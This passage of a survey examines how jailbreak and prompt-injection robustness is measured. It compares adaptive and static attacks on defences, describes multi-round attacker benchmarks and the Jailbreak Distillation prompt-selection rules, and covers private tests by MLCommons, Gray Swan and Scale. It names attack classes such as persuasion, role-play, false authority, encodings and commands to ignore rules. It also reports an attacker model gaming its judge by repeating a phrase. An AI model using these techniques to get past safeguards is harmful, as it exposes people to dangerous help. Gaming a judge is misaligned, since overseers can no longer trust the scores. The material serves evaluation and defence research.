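| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
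| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never worked, even with no defence. A tester who used only that attack would have called all eight versions perfectly robust, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them at rates from 47% to 81%.

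Nasr and colleagues say that defences based on instructions add no robustness. The GPT-5 Mini results are less clear, since the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting may have caused the drop, but the team ran each search only once and thinks results vary a lot from run to run. PIGuard lowered the rate for both models, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

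People did better than the automated search. At least one participant broke each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search broke 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people might attempt a scenario and the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the search beat the other two.

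These results support part of what Tramèr and colleagues said about automation. General search methods broke most of the defences, but the team still chose a method for each defence, and the search missed weaknesses that people found.

### A benchmark with up to 15 rounds

Breaking a defence is easier than building a benchmark that compares models fairly. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents one with 21 scenarios, mostly about prompt injection and leaks of private data. In one, a model weighs reviews of a research paper while the attacker controls the author's reply to the reviewers. The attack succeeds if the model accepts the paper. Software checks the result, so no judge has to decide what counts as harmful.

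The attacker is a language model that gets up to 15 rounds and sees the target's earlier responses, while the target starts afresh each round. The team used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and targets in 945 contests.

In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% of the time against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini. Jain and colleagues had reported slightly higher rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%, in an abstract for ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference. The first-round rates may understate what a good single attempt could do, since an attacker with 15 rounds can use the first to explore.

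The team ran a control on three scenarios to separate learning from the effect of extra tries. Attackers given 15 tries succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the responses, and in none when they could not. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the target may have approved code that the attacker had already repaired. Even so, 11 against none is a large difference, so most of the gain in these scenarios came from learning.

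Opus and Gemini also had opposite weaknesses that the average scores did not show. In a larger repeat, attackers got Opus to reveal a previous user's secret in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. When the attacker claimed false authority in the paper-review scenario, the attack worked on Gemini 26 times out of 60, on GPT-5.4 once and on Opus never. A fixed set of prompts that concentrated on one of these weaknesses would make a model with the other weakness look safe.

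### Three Anthropic models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the red-team study of Anthropic models mentioned earlier, Nicola Franco used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a response as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Static attacks, which use fixed disguises such as encodings and templates, succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of about 47,000 on Fable 5, compared with roughly 9% and 5% for the adaptive search.

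Robustness did not improve steadily from one version to the next. Franco ran two classes of attack on all three models, the adaptive search and a single-shot persuasion attack. Their combined success rate was 5.76% on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on the newer Fable 5.1. However, the adaptive search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1.

Two things make the overall comparison less certain. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, so some of the increase may come from a better attacker. The ranking also depends on the judging rule. Fable 5 was the most robust under every rule, but Opus 4.8 looked worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two judges were enough to call a response harmful.

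Fable 5 also gave no response to 44% of the attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Some of these missing responses may have come from Anthropic's filters, which can leave a flagged request unanswered. Among attacks that got a response, the adaptive search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. These similar rates suggest that the underlying models differ less under adaptive search than the headline figures imply, though someone assessing the whole product should still count a missing response as safe.

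Persuasion accounts for most of the change between the two Fable versions. Even among attacks that got a response, its success rate rose from 0.7% to 9.5%. An attacker model writes new text for each request, so the attack differs from a published list, although it is not adaptive in the usual sense. New wording can therefore reveal a large weakness even without feedback.

### Comparing models that face different attacks

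Adaptive testing has an obvious drawback, which is that it can be unfair. If each model faces different prompts, one might get a lower score because the attacker's search happened to go badly. Supporters reply that every model still goes through the same procedure. Two models tested by the same attacker, with the same requests, judge and number of tries, have had the same opportunity to fail.

Using the same attacker to compare two models' robustness works only if the attacker suits both equally well. In the contests that Jain and colleagues ran, Opus succeeded in 16.8% of its attacks and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%, even though they attacked the same three targets. As an attacker, Gemini broke another copy of itself 22.9% of the time and each of the other two models 6.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 broke GPT-5.4 and Gemini equally often. Attacker models can also refuse to carry out an attack, which makes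 the target look safer.

Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, found the same problem with three automatic tools designed to improve ordinary prompts. They used the tools to change a model's standing instructions so that its responses became more harmful. A judge model scored the danger of each response from 0 to 1. With the most effective tool, the average rose from 0.09 to 0.79 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and from 0.05 to 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with two of the tools, but with the third, Gemini scored 0.73 and Qwen 0.48.

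A benchmark result depends less on any one attacker if the benchmark uses several and counts a request as broken when any of them succeeds. Jain and colleagues found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs with three attacker models as with the best one alone. The three together also had three times as many contests, which may explain part of the gain.

An adaptive attacker may also learn to exploit the judge. One of the attackers trained by Nasr and colleagues learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed no real weakness in the defence, so the team checked its successful attacks by hand. Shamsi and colleagues used one judge both to guide their search and to report the results, and manually checked only 25 responses. A benchmark should use a separate judge for the final score, as HarmBench does, and people should check a sample of the successes.

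### How much effort to allow

Supporters of adaptive attacks disagree about whether to limit attackers' computing power. Athalye and colleagues consider artificial limits meaningless, since a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues agree, and say that a defence isn't truly secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day.

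That standard makes sense for a paper claiming that a defence stops attacks, because one successful attack within the threat model refutes the claim. But a benchmark has to limit the attacker's effort, since unlimited effort might raise the attack success rate to 100% for every model. A fixed limit lets testers compare models that can all be broken eventually, but a low attack success rate under that limit does not show that a model is safe from someone willing to put in more effort.

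Testers can show more by reporting success at every budget up to the limit:

$$A(b) = \frac{\text{requests broken within } b \text{ queries}}{\text{requests tested}}$$

Plotting $A(b)$ gives an effort curve. One model might do better than another at 10 queries and worse at 500, which a single score wouldn't show. Some researchers would rather report effort as the time, money or skill needed to break a model.

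The existing curves have different shapes. In Jain and colleagues' contests, success was still rising at the 15-round limit, so the final rates depend partly on where the contests stopped. Nasr and colleagues' search mostly levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. In Franco's study, about half of the adaptive search's successes on each Fable model came at the first of three steps.

A flat curve can understate a model's vulnerability. In the 29 scenarios that people also attempted, the search broke 69% and people broke the rest, so the search had stopped finding successful attacks while weaknesses remained.

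### What closed models rule out

Outsiders cannot run every adaptive attack on a closed model. *SoK*, a survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), lists 34 jailbreak methods and the access each one needs. Six need the model's weights, and the other 28 need only to send inputs and read responses, although three of these also use a surrogate model. Lacking access to the weights may not matter much for now, since Nasr and colleagues found that searches that work directly on text were more reliable than gradient search.

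Missing information about the safeguards is a bigger problem. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the filter's verdict and confidence score when attacking filters. A commercial product may return only a refusal, so the attacker can't tell whether a new version of the attack came close to working. Knowledge of the defence can also matter. For example, knowing how MELON worked raised attack success from 76% to 95%. An outside test of a closed product may therefore understate what a well-informed attacker could do.

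An adaptive search also sends far more harmful requests than a static test, so it is more likely to trigger account restrictions. If the provider tightens its safeguards during the search, the later rounds test a different system from the earlier ones. A provider could exempt testers from account restrictions, but the score would then leave out a protection that real attackers face.

An attack's success can depend on whether the target has access to earlier rounds of the attack. In one experiment by Jain and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the target started afresh each round and in 17 of 54 when it had access to the earlier rounds. The first figure is more relevant to a determined attacker, who can usually open a new conversation. The second is more relevant if the provider links a user's conversations.

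Publishing the attacker's code would help others repeat the test, but it would also let developers train their models against that attacker. A standard adaptive attacker could then become as easy to prepare for as a list of prompts. Testers can replace it with a stronger one, as Franco did when the first attacker model fell behind. AI agents can now develop new attacks with little human help. Each replacement makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, unless testers also run the new attacker on the older models.

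## The case for regenerating the test set

An adaptive attacker sends each model different prompts, so a comparison between two models depends partly on how well the attacker suits each one. A published list of attacks gives every model the same prompts, but providers can patch against it. Some researchers therefore want to use a shared list but replace it often. They would run the resource-intensive attacks in advance on models they can access freely, save the prompts that work, send those prompts to every model in a round of testing, and build a new set for the next round. On the strictest version of this view, a test set is valid for only one round, and the benchmark is the procedure that produces the sets.

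If a provider has only blocked the wording of last year's prompts, a new set should expose that across the whole benchmark, as the reworded attack did in the invented example of a patched product. Contamination also matters less when no model will be tested on the old prompts again.

Some other automated tests also generate new prompts, but different ones for each model. In *AgenticEval* (2025), for example, an AI agent studies the tested model's failures and targets its weaknesses in the next round.

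### How Jailbreak Distillation builds a test

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University, worked the idea out in detail in *Jailbreak Distillation*. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the harmful requests. The team took 200 from HarmBench.
2. Choose a few development models, whose only role is to help build the test. The team used four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B.
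3. Run several existing attacks on every development model for every request, and collect the resulting prompts in a pool.
4. Try the prompts on all the development models and keep a fixed number, following a selection rule. The team kept 500.

The team built one test from four single-prompt attacks and another from four multi-turn attacks. All the searching happens while a test is being built, so testing another model afterward takes only 500 prompts and a judge.

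Other researchers had tried to improve the attacks so that each prompt would work on more models. Zhang and colleagues instead generate many prompts with ordinary attacks and pick the best. This works only if success on several small models predicts success on models not used to build the test.

### Four measures of a test

The team proposed four measures of how good a test is. They calculate them on evaluation models, which they keep separate from the development models. Effectiveness is the average attack success rate across the $M$ evaluation models:

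$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{attack success rate of model } m$$

Separability measures how well the test tells models apart. For each model, the team repeatedly draws a random sample of the test's prompts, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the attack success rate. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. Two models count as separated if their intervals do not overlap:

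$$\text{separability} = \frac{\text{pairs of models whose intervals do not overlap}}{\text{all pairs of models}}$$

Coverage is the share of the harmful requests with at least one prompt in the test. Versatility is the share of requests for which at least one prompt succeeds, averaged over the evaluation models. With 500 prompts for 200 requests, most requests get several tries, which raises versatility just as it raises an attack success rate that counts the best of $K$ attempts.

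### Choosing the prompts

Zhang and colleagues compared three selection rules with picking prompts at random. RankBySuccess keeps the prompts that break the most development models. BestPerGoal takes each harmful request in turn and adds the prompt that breaks the most models not yet broken on that request. CombinedSelection takes the best prompt for each request and fills the remaining places using RankBySuccess.

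In the following invented example, the pool has six prompts for three harmful requests, and the test can include four of those prompts. A, B, C and D are development models. X and Y are new models that the tester wants to compare.

| Prompt | Harmful request | Development models it breaks | Breaks X? | Breaks Y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1 | A, B, C | Yes | Yes |
| 1b | 1 | A, B | Yes | Yes |
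| 1c | 1 | D | No | Yes |
| 2a | 2 | A, B, C, D | Yes | Yes |
| 2b | 2 | A, B, C | Yes | Yes |
| 3a | 3 | A | No | Yes |

The three rules produce different tests:

| Rule | Prompts kept | Requests covered | Success on X | Success on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankBySuccess | 1a, 1b, 2a, 2b | 2 of 3 | 100% | 100% |
| BestPerGoal | 1a, 2a, 3a, 1c | 3 of 3 | 50% | 100% |
| CombinedSelection | 1a, 2a, 3a, 2b | 3 of 3 | 75% | 100% |

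BestPerGoal adds 1c last because the test already has a prompt that breaks A, B and C on request 1, and only 1c breaks D. RankBySuccess finds the most harmful responses, but it makes X and Y look equally weak because it discards the prompts that broke only one development model, and those prompts would show that X is safer.

### The price of a high success rate

The results for single-prompt attacks on ten evaluation models show the same trade-off:

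| Test | Effectiveness | Coverage | Versatility | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's plain requests | 18.4% | 100% | 18.4% | 75.6% |
| One persuasion attack, without selection | 69.9% | 98.5% | 76.2% | 77.8% |
| Random selection from the pool | 53.1% | 95% | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| RankBySuccess | 81.8% | 77.5% | 66.9% | 71.1% |
| BestPerGoal | 73.3% | 100% | 85.4% | 84.4% |
| CombinedSelection | 80.3% | 100% | 81.0% | 75.6% |

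The gap between 18.4% for plain requests and 81.8% for selected prompts overstates the effect of selection, because the plain requests contain no attack. Prompts drawn at random from the pool already reach 53.1%, so selection accounts for the remaining 29 points. A single persuasion attack reached 69.9% without selection, which suggests that the choice of attacks matters about as much as the choice of prompts.

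Ten models make 45 pairs. RankBySuccess separated 32 of them, the plain requests 34, BestPerGoal 38, and random selection 39. A benchmark builder who wants to rank models would therefore do worse with the most successful prompts than with prompts drawn at random.

The likely reason is that at least six of the ten models had attack success rates of 90% or more with RankBySuccess, which leaves little room for differences between models. The rule also dropped 45 of the 200 harmful requests, so the test would miss a model's weaknesses on those requests.

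The trade-off does not always take this form. In the conversation test, BestPerGoal scored lower than CombinedSelection on both effectiveness (64.0% against 78.1%) and separability (62.2% against 80.0%).

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) build separation into the choice of prompts in *SSP-Bench*, a regenerated test of safety, privacy and two other properties. If a share $p$ of models responds acceptably to a prompt, the prompt scores

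$$p(1-p)$$

which is highest when half the models fail and zero when all of them do the same thing. This score gets the most weight in their selection, ahead of difficulty, novelty and variety. On the safety test, random selection separated 85.2% of model pairs, choosing only for difficulty separated 93.2%, and the full rule separated 94.2%. (Their standard is easier to meet, since they count two models as separated if their scores differ by more than one percentage point.)

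Choosing harder prompts thus improved separation in one study and reduced it in the other, probably because the studies had different starting points. In *SSP-Bench*, models still gave safe responses to most of the selected prompts, so harder prompts moved the scores towards the middle of the scale. In Zhang and colleagues' pool, the attacks already succeeded about half the time, so harder prompts pushed the scores towards the limit. A test builder should therefore aim for a moderate attack success rate and recheck it for each new generation of models.

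### Models that had no part in the construction

Zhang and colleagues also ran the RankBySuccess test on 13 models they had not used to build it. These included larger and newer relatives of the development models, three specialised models, and the closed models GPT-4o and o1. The attack success rate was above 60% on every model, and on ten of them it was higher than the average for the development models. Llama 2, an unusually cautious model, pulled that average down, so the comparison is less impressive than it sounds. The results for GPT-4o and o1 are stronger evidence, because the team built the test on much smaller models from other companies.

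One evaluation model from the main experiment, a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, is missing from this list of 13. Circuit breakers are a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. The RankBySuccess prompts worked on this model only 7.0% of the time. The average success rate was 81.8% across all ten evaluation models and would be about 90% without this one.

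The development models all rely on conventional refusal training, so prompts chosen for beating them may be a poor test of a model with a different kind of defence. The 7.0% may therefore overstate how robust circuit breakers are, since nobody designed these prompts to get past them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not replace red-teaming.

A jailbreak's success rate can also vary widely between models. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 published attacks on ten models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, every attack succeeded at least half the time. On GPT-5.1, the rates ranged from 0% to 94%, and six attacks never worked. If a builder selects prompts by testing them on small models, the set could be full of attacks that newer models have learned to refuse. It could also lack attacks that are too complicated for a small model to follow but work on a large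 one. How often attacks transfer between models limits how far anyone can trust a test built this way.

### Whether a rebuilt test gives the same ranking

Replacing the test is useful only if the ranking of models depends on the models rather than on which prompts were chosen. Zhang and colleagues compared their original RankBySuccess test with five variants using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. The lowest value came from a new set that reused none of the original prompts, where 4 of the 45 pairs switched order.

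They also checked for bias towards or against the development models' families. Removing both Llama models from the construction lowered the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 70B from 93.8% to 93.6%. Removing Gemma 2 9B lowered the rate on its larger version from 90.2% to 88.6%. Both changes are small, but a moderate bias would be hard to see with scores this close to 100%.

Deniz and colleagues later ran a test with a different procedure. A language model wrote the safety prompts from a database of real AI incidents rather than from published attacks, and automatic checks removed prompts that were off topic or did not ask for anything harmful. The tested models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, none of which had helped to select the prompts. The safety rankings from three independent runs, each with new prompts, agreed closely, with an average tau of about 0.93.

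They also checked whether small models are good enough to give feedback while the prompts are being written. The team replaced the three original feedback models, which were open-weight and had 2 to 3 billion parameters, with three stronger commercial models and rebuilt the safety test. The new ranking had a tau of 0.93 with the old one. This is encouraging, but it only partly tests Zhang and colleagues' assumption. A separate group of models, with up to 70 billion parameters, helped choose the final prompts in both versions, which may account for some of the agreement.

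All these comparisons rebuild a test at about the same time, with the same procedure and mostly the same attacks and development models. They show that chance differences between the rebuilt sets have little effect on the ranking, but not whether a set built next year, from new attacks and new development models, would rank today's models the same way.

### A rebuilt test on 2026 models

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) rebuilds a safety benchmark from 2024. It replaces every prompt and uses software to search new laws and policies for harms the old version lacked, which added 21 categories to the original 314. Jailbreak Distillation can change the attacks while keeping the same 200 harmful requests, but AIR-BENCH Live also updates the requests.

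They ran the old and new English prompts on 14 models with the same judge. Scores, which run from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal, averaged 0.06 lower on the new prompts. The drop was 0.20 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.19 for Kimi K2, which had outscored Grok 4.3 on the old set and fell behind it on the new one. Contamination might explain some of this, since developers could have trained on the 2024 prompts. But Llama 3 8B, which Meta released before the 2024 benchmark came out, also scored 0.09 lower, so at least part of the average drop probably comes from harder prompts.

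The new prompts did not help compare the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both models scored a perfect 1.00 on both sets because the providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. New wording cannot fix saturation if the attacks are too weak, and the only jailbreak technique in this version was an appeal to authority. Stronger attacks might have got some prompts past the filters. The test shows that both products block this kind of prompt, but it gives no information about the models behind the filters.

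### What the success rate means

Zhang and colleagues kept those prompts because they had already worked on several models, so an effectiveness of 81.8% does not mean that an attacker would succeed four times out of five. An ordinary user would not have these prompts, while a determined attacker could adapt to the target and might do better. The benchmark's builder can also raise or lower the figure without any change in the models being tested. Effectiveness went up when Zhang and colleagues added more development models and attacks.

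The same caution applies to other benchmarks that choose their attacks by results. Maple and colleagues picked the attack settings with the highest success rates for the MLCommons benchmark, although they used separate prompts to make the choice. Selected attacks are useful for comparing models within one round, where every model faces the same ones, but their success rates do not estimate how often people get harmful help in practice.

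Scores from different rounds are not directly comparable, and neither are scores from the two versions of the MLCommons benchmark. Naphade and colleagues could measure the difference between their editions because they ran both on the same models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends dating each release and keeping some items unchanged while replacing others. The unchanged items are still at risk of exposure.

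### How easy it is to renew the test

Rebuilding takes little human work, but it can take a lot of computation. For one of their attacks, Zhang and colleagues found that half of the recommended preparation would take more than seven days on a high-end processor, so they stopped it early. New attacks also need working code before they can join the pool. Fang and colleagues have made writing that code much faster with AI agents that turn a published paper into a runnable attack in 28 minutes on average. The success rates of the 30 attacks they reproduced differed from the published rates by an average of 5.7 percentage points in either direction.

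By April 2026, almost a year after the Jailbreak Distillation paper first appeared, Zhang and colleagues had released the benchmark's prompts but were still preparing the code that generates them. Anyone could train a model on those prompts, but other researchers would have had to write their own software to generate a new set.

Releasing the code would solve that problem, but developers could then train against the procedure before the next edition, as they could against a published adaptive attacker. Keeping the code or the choice of attacks secret would prevent this, but outsiders would have to take the quality of each new edition on trust.

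## The case for private tests kept by an independent body

Supporters of private testing see a benchmark used for purchasing or regulation as a kind of exam. A developer with a good score gains customers or permission to sell, so it has a reason to prepare for the questions. The strictest supporters hold that a test item can't be used again once it is published, and that nobody should base a purchase or a regulatory decision on a score the developer could have prepared for. Supporters want an independent body to write the test, keep the items and the judge secret, and add new items as attackers improve. They accept that outsiders will have to take some things on trust.

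Secrecy also limits misuse. Maple and colleagues point out that a benchmark's attacks can help real attackers, especially when the attacks work on open-weight models, which nobody can patch centrally.

Some benchmarks should stay public, because researchers need to share test items to compare methods and find out why a model failed. The argument for secrecy applies to tests that inform decisions, and MLCommons wants its jailbreak benchmark to be one of them. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* offers the benchmark's results as evidence for audits under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

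### How BenchRisk rates a benchmark

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, tried to rate how far people can rely on a benchmark when making decisions. They read the public documentation of 26 language model benchmarks and listed 57 failure modes (ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it) and 196 mitigations. Their rating system, BenchRisk, gives each benchmark five scores, for how much it covers, how easy it is to understand, how consistent its results are, how correct they are, and how well it holds up over time, which they call longevity.

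Each failure mode has a severity $s$ between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1, the worst case. Each mitigation $i$ that the benchmark has adopted removes a share $a_i$ of the remaining likelihood and a share $b_i$ of the remaining severity. The benchmark earns the total reduction in risk:

$$\text{points} = s - s\prod_i (1-a_i)(1-b_i)$$

BenchRisk adds up the points for each of the five scores and converts the totals to a scale from 0 to 100.

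Letting developers run the benchmark as often as they like is a failure mode with a severity of 0.8. Restricting the runs lowers its likelihood by 0.7 but leaves its severity unchanged, so the restriction is worth $0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.56$ points, rounded to 0.6 in the paper. AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, gets these points, while WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, gets none.

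Even a hidden test can give misleading scores if developers can run it as often as they like. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a hidden test of 500 requests, and every version has a true unsafe rate of 10%. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 will be about 7.5% on average. The developer can advertise that figure without having seen any of the requests or made the model safer.

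Secrecy isn't always the best mitigation. AILuminate scores 0.7 points for keeping its judge private so that developers can't build it into their products as a filter. WinoGrande scores 0.8 because it has a fixed list of correct answers and needs no judge. This higher score supports the simple goals that supporters of open testing recommend.

Experts estimated the severities and reductions rather than measuring them. When five reviewers separately rated one benchmark, their agreement was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance).

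### Whether hidden tests last longer

AILuminate scored 75 for longevity on BenchRisk. The private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, scored 52, and the public version scored 9. No other benchmark scored above 28, and 20 of the 26 scored 11 or less. These results follow largely from the scoring rule, which gives longevity points for confidentiality, so a private benchmark will score well whether or not confidentiality keeps it useful.

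To look for signs that keeping tests private helps, McGregor and colleagues compared how quickly models had improved on seven benchmarks that were at least a year old and had a human score for comparison. Between 2019 and mid-2024, progress was slow on ARC-AGI, the only private benchmark, and faster on the other six. But ARC-AGI's puzzles may have been harder, and the team calls the sample "far too small" to support a conclusion.

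ARC-AGI also shows that secrecy has limits. Entrants in its competitions ran about 10,000 evaluations over four years, and its creators suspect that entries had become fitted to the hidden puzzles.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found that keeping a benchmark's test private made little difference to whether it was saturated. The study examined 60 benchmarks and measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical uncertainty in the scores. Nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be. Anka Reuel, one of its two lead authors, had also worked on BenchRisk.

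Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. It also covered general tests of ability, which saturate when models master the task, even if the questions are hidden. Neither study shows how long a hidden jailbreak test stays useful. Published attacks provide better evidence for secrecy. For example, the strings in the JailbreakBench archive mostly stopped working on GPT-3.5 after their release.

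There is also reason to be cautious about AILuminate's high rating. BenchRisk began as a list of problems that MLCommons had found in its own earlier safety benchmark, and five of BenchRisk's 11 authors also worked on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably favours the benchmarks they examined first, both from MLCommons.

### The MLCommons results

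Version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, from October 2026, follows much of this approach. Its attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% across eight open-weight models, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points.

MLCommons limited its own discretion over which models to test. It ranked the models available from one hosting company by downloads over the previous month and took at most one per developer in each of two size classes. It gave developers 14 days' notice. Two of the ten chosen models became unavailable before testing finished.

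The average gap hides large differences between kinds of harm:

| Category | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 points |
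| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

Under attack, the rates for all 11 categories were between 14.78% and 22.66%. The models had refused plain requests about violent crime far more reliably than those about hate, and the attacks removed most of that difference. Maple and colleagues suggest that the attacks disguise a request so that the model no longer recognises it, which matters most where the model would otherwise have refused. The rates for plain requests come from small samples, though. Each category had 24 requests, put to eight models, so 1.56% is three responses out of 192.

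Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text each had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the rate for plain requests.

The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points. All three models with negative gaps were among the five larger ones.

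### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

MLCommons publishes each model's overall grade and Resilience Gap. It also publishes results for each category of harm and class of attack, but only averaged over all eight models. Readers can see the judge's scoring rules and error rates, but not which attacks MLCommons used, the attacked prompts, the code, or the models and instructions that make up the judge.

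Publication can't be undone, so Maple and colleagues weighed the worst realistic harm from each release rather than the most likely one. They don't expect to ever publish individual models' results for indiscriminate weapons. They hope to publish those for child sexual exploitation later, because experts told them the results would help organisations that respond to abuse. Before doing so, they want margins of error that account for the judge's mistakes, which are still too frequent.

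For now, a school can find out a model's overall grade but not how it handles requests about self-harm, which may be what the school most needs to know. The school can at least see which model got which grade, whereas MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the results page for the earlier version, left out the models' names.

The test is also only partly private. Its 264 plain requests come from AILuminate's public practice set, so a developer could already have trained on them. Only the attacked versions are secret. MLCommons plans to take future requests from AILuminate's hidden set.

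MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a public set and a hidden set, each with 12,000 prompts per language. MLCommons balanced them so that a model should score about the same on both. A model that does much better on the public set has probably trained on it, so comparing the two scores is a useful check for contamination.

### Private tests run by companies

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, keeps its test items private and uses them on closed models. In early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Two of the benchmarks, each covering 54 models, use jailbreaks to seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Among the closed models added in November, jailbreaks succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4% of attempts on the chemical test and 2.9% on the biological one, and against Gemini 4 Neon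 in 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates are for a single attempt, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often.

The attacks come from public competitions, which have paid more than $1 million in prizes since September 2024. Using human attackers is a strength, because they found much that automated search missed in the tests of 12 published defences. The competitions also give Gray Swan a steady supply of new attacks. But competitors typed those attacks into models from many companies, and the providers could have kept copies before the attacks became part of a private test, unless Gray Swan had agreements to prevent it.

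Scale AI, which also supplies training data, runs the *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard. Ten full-time staff wrote its 1,000 prompts, mostly without targeting a particular model. A response counts as highly harmful only if three human specialists agree, and the leaderboard ranks models from fewest such responses to most. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first with 8, give or take 8, and GPT-4o came last with 67, give or take 17. The ranges for the top six models overlap, so the order among them means little.

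Scale seems to have stopped maintaining the leaderboard. Its last update was on 23 July 2025, and all eight models on it date from 2024 or earlier. The menu in a January 2026 copy of the site appears to list it among the "legacy" leaderboards. Neglect does more damage to a private test than to a public one. Researchers still run HarmBench on new models whether or not its creators do, but only Scale can run the leaderboard's 1,000 prompts.

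### Whether the keeper is independent

A private test also gives its keeper a lot of power. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, take Scale as their main example. Scale's customers included OpenAI and Cohere, and it also rated OpenAI's models. A company that sells training data to a developer has a reason to write tests that suit the developer's models. Even without that motive, the people who judge the responses may prefer a style they helped to teach.

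They simulated this second problem with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet standing in for two such companies. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged the two copies' responses to about 800 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, and Claude preferred its own 60.9% of the time. The choice of judge changed the result, but the experiment can't show which judge was biased, since the Claude-trained copy may have been somewhat better. It also measured general preference, and reviewers who only have to decide whether a response is harmful might be less swayed by style.

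Bansal and Maini want evaluators to disclose their financial ties, and want models to be trained and tested by different organisations. Gray Swan would struggle to meet that standard. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it markets its testing to the companies whose models it rates. It has an independence policy, but one of its latest results is for a version of a Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so it may have rated a model it helped to make.

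MLCommons is a consortium whose members include technology companies. People from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA helped write its jailbreak benchmark, and Google made two of the eight models tested. MLCommons defends its independence by saying that it develops its tests openly, buys prompts from several suppliers and has directors with a legal duty to the organisation. It also says that developers have little long-term incentive to cheat, which seems somewhat inconsistent with hiding the official prompts.

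Even honest keepers make mistakes, and secrecy makes those mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Because the requests were public, Chouldechova and colleagues could show that some supposedly harmful ones were not harmful. In the MLCommons test, only someone with access to the secret attacks could have noticed that one of them relied on one of the models being tested.

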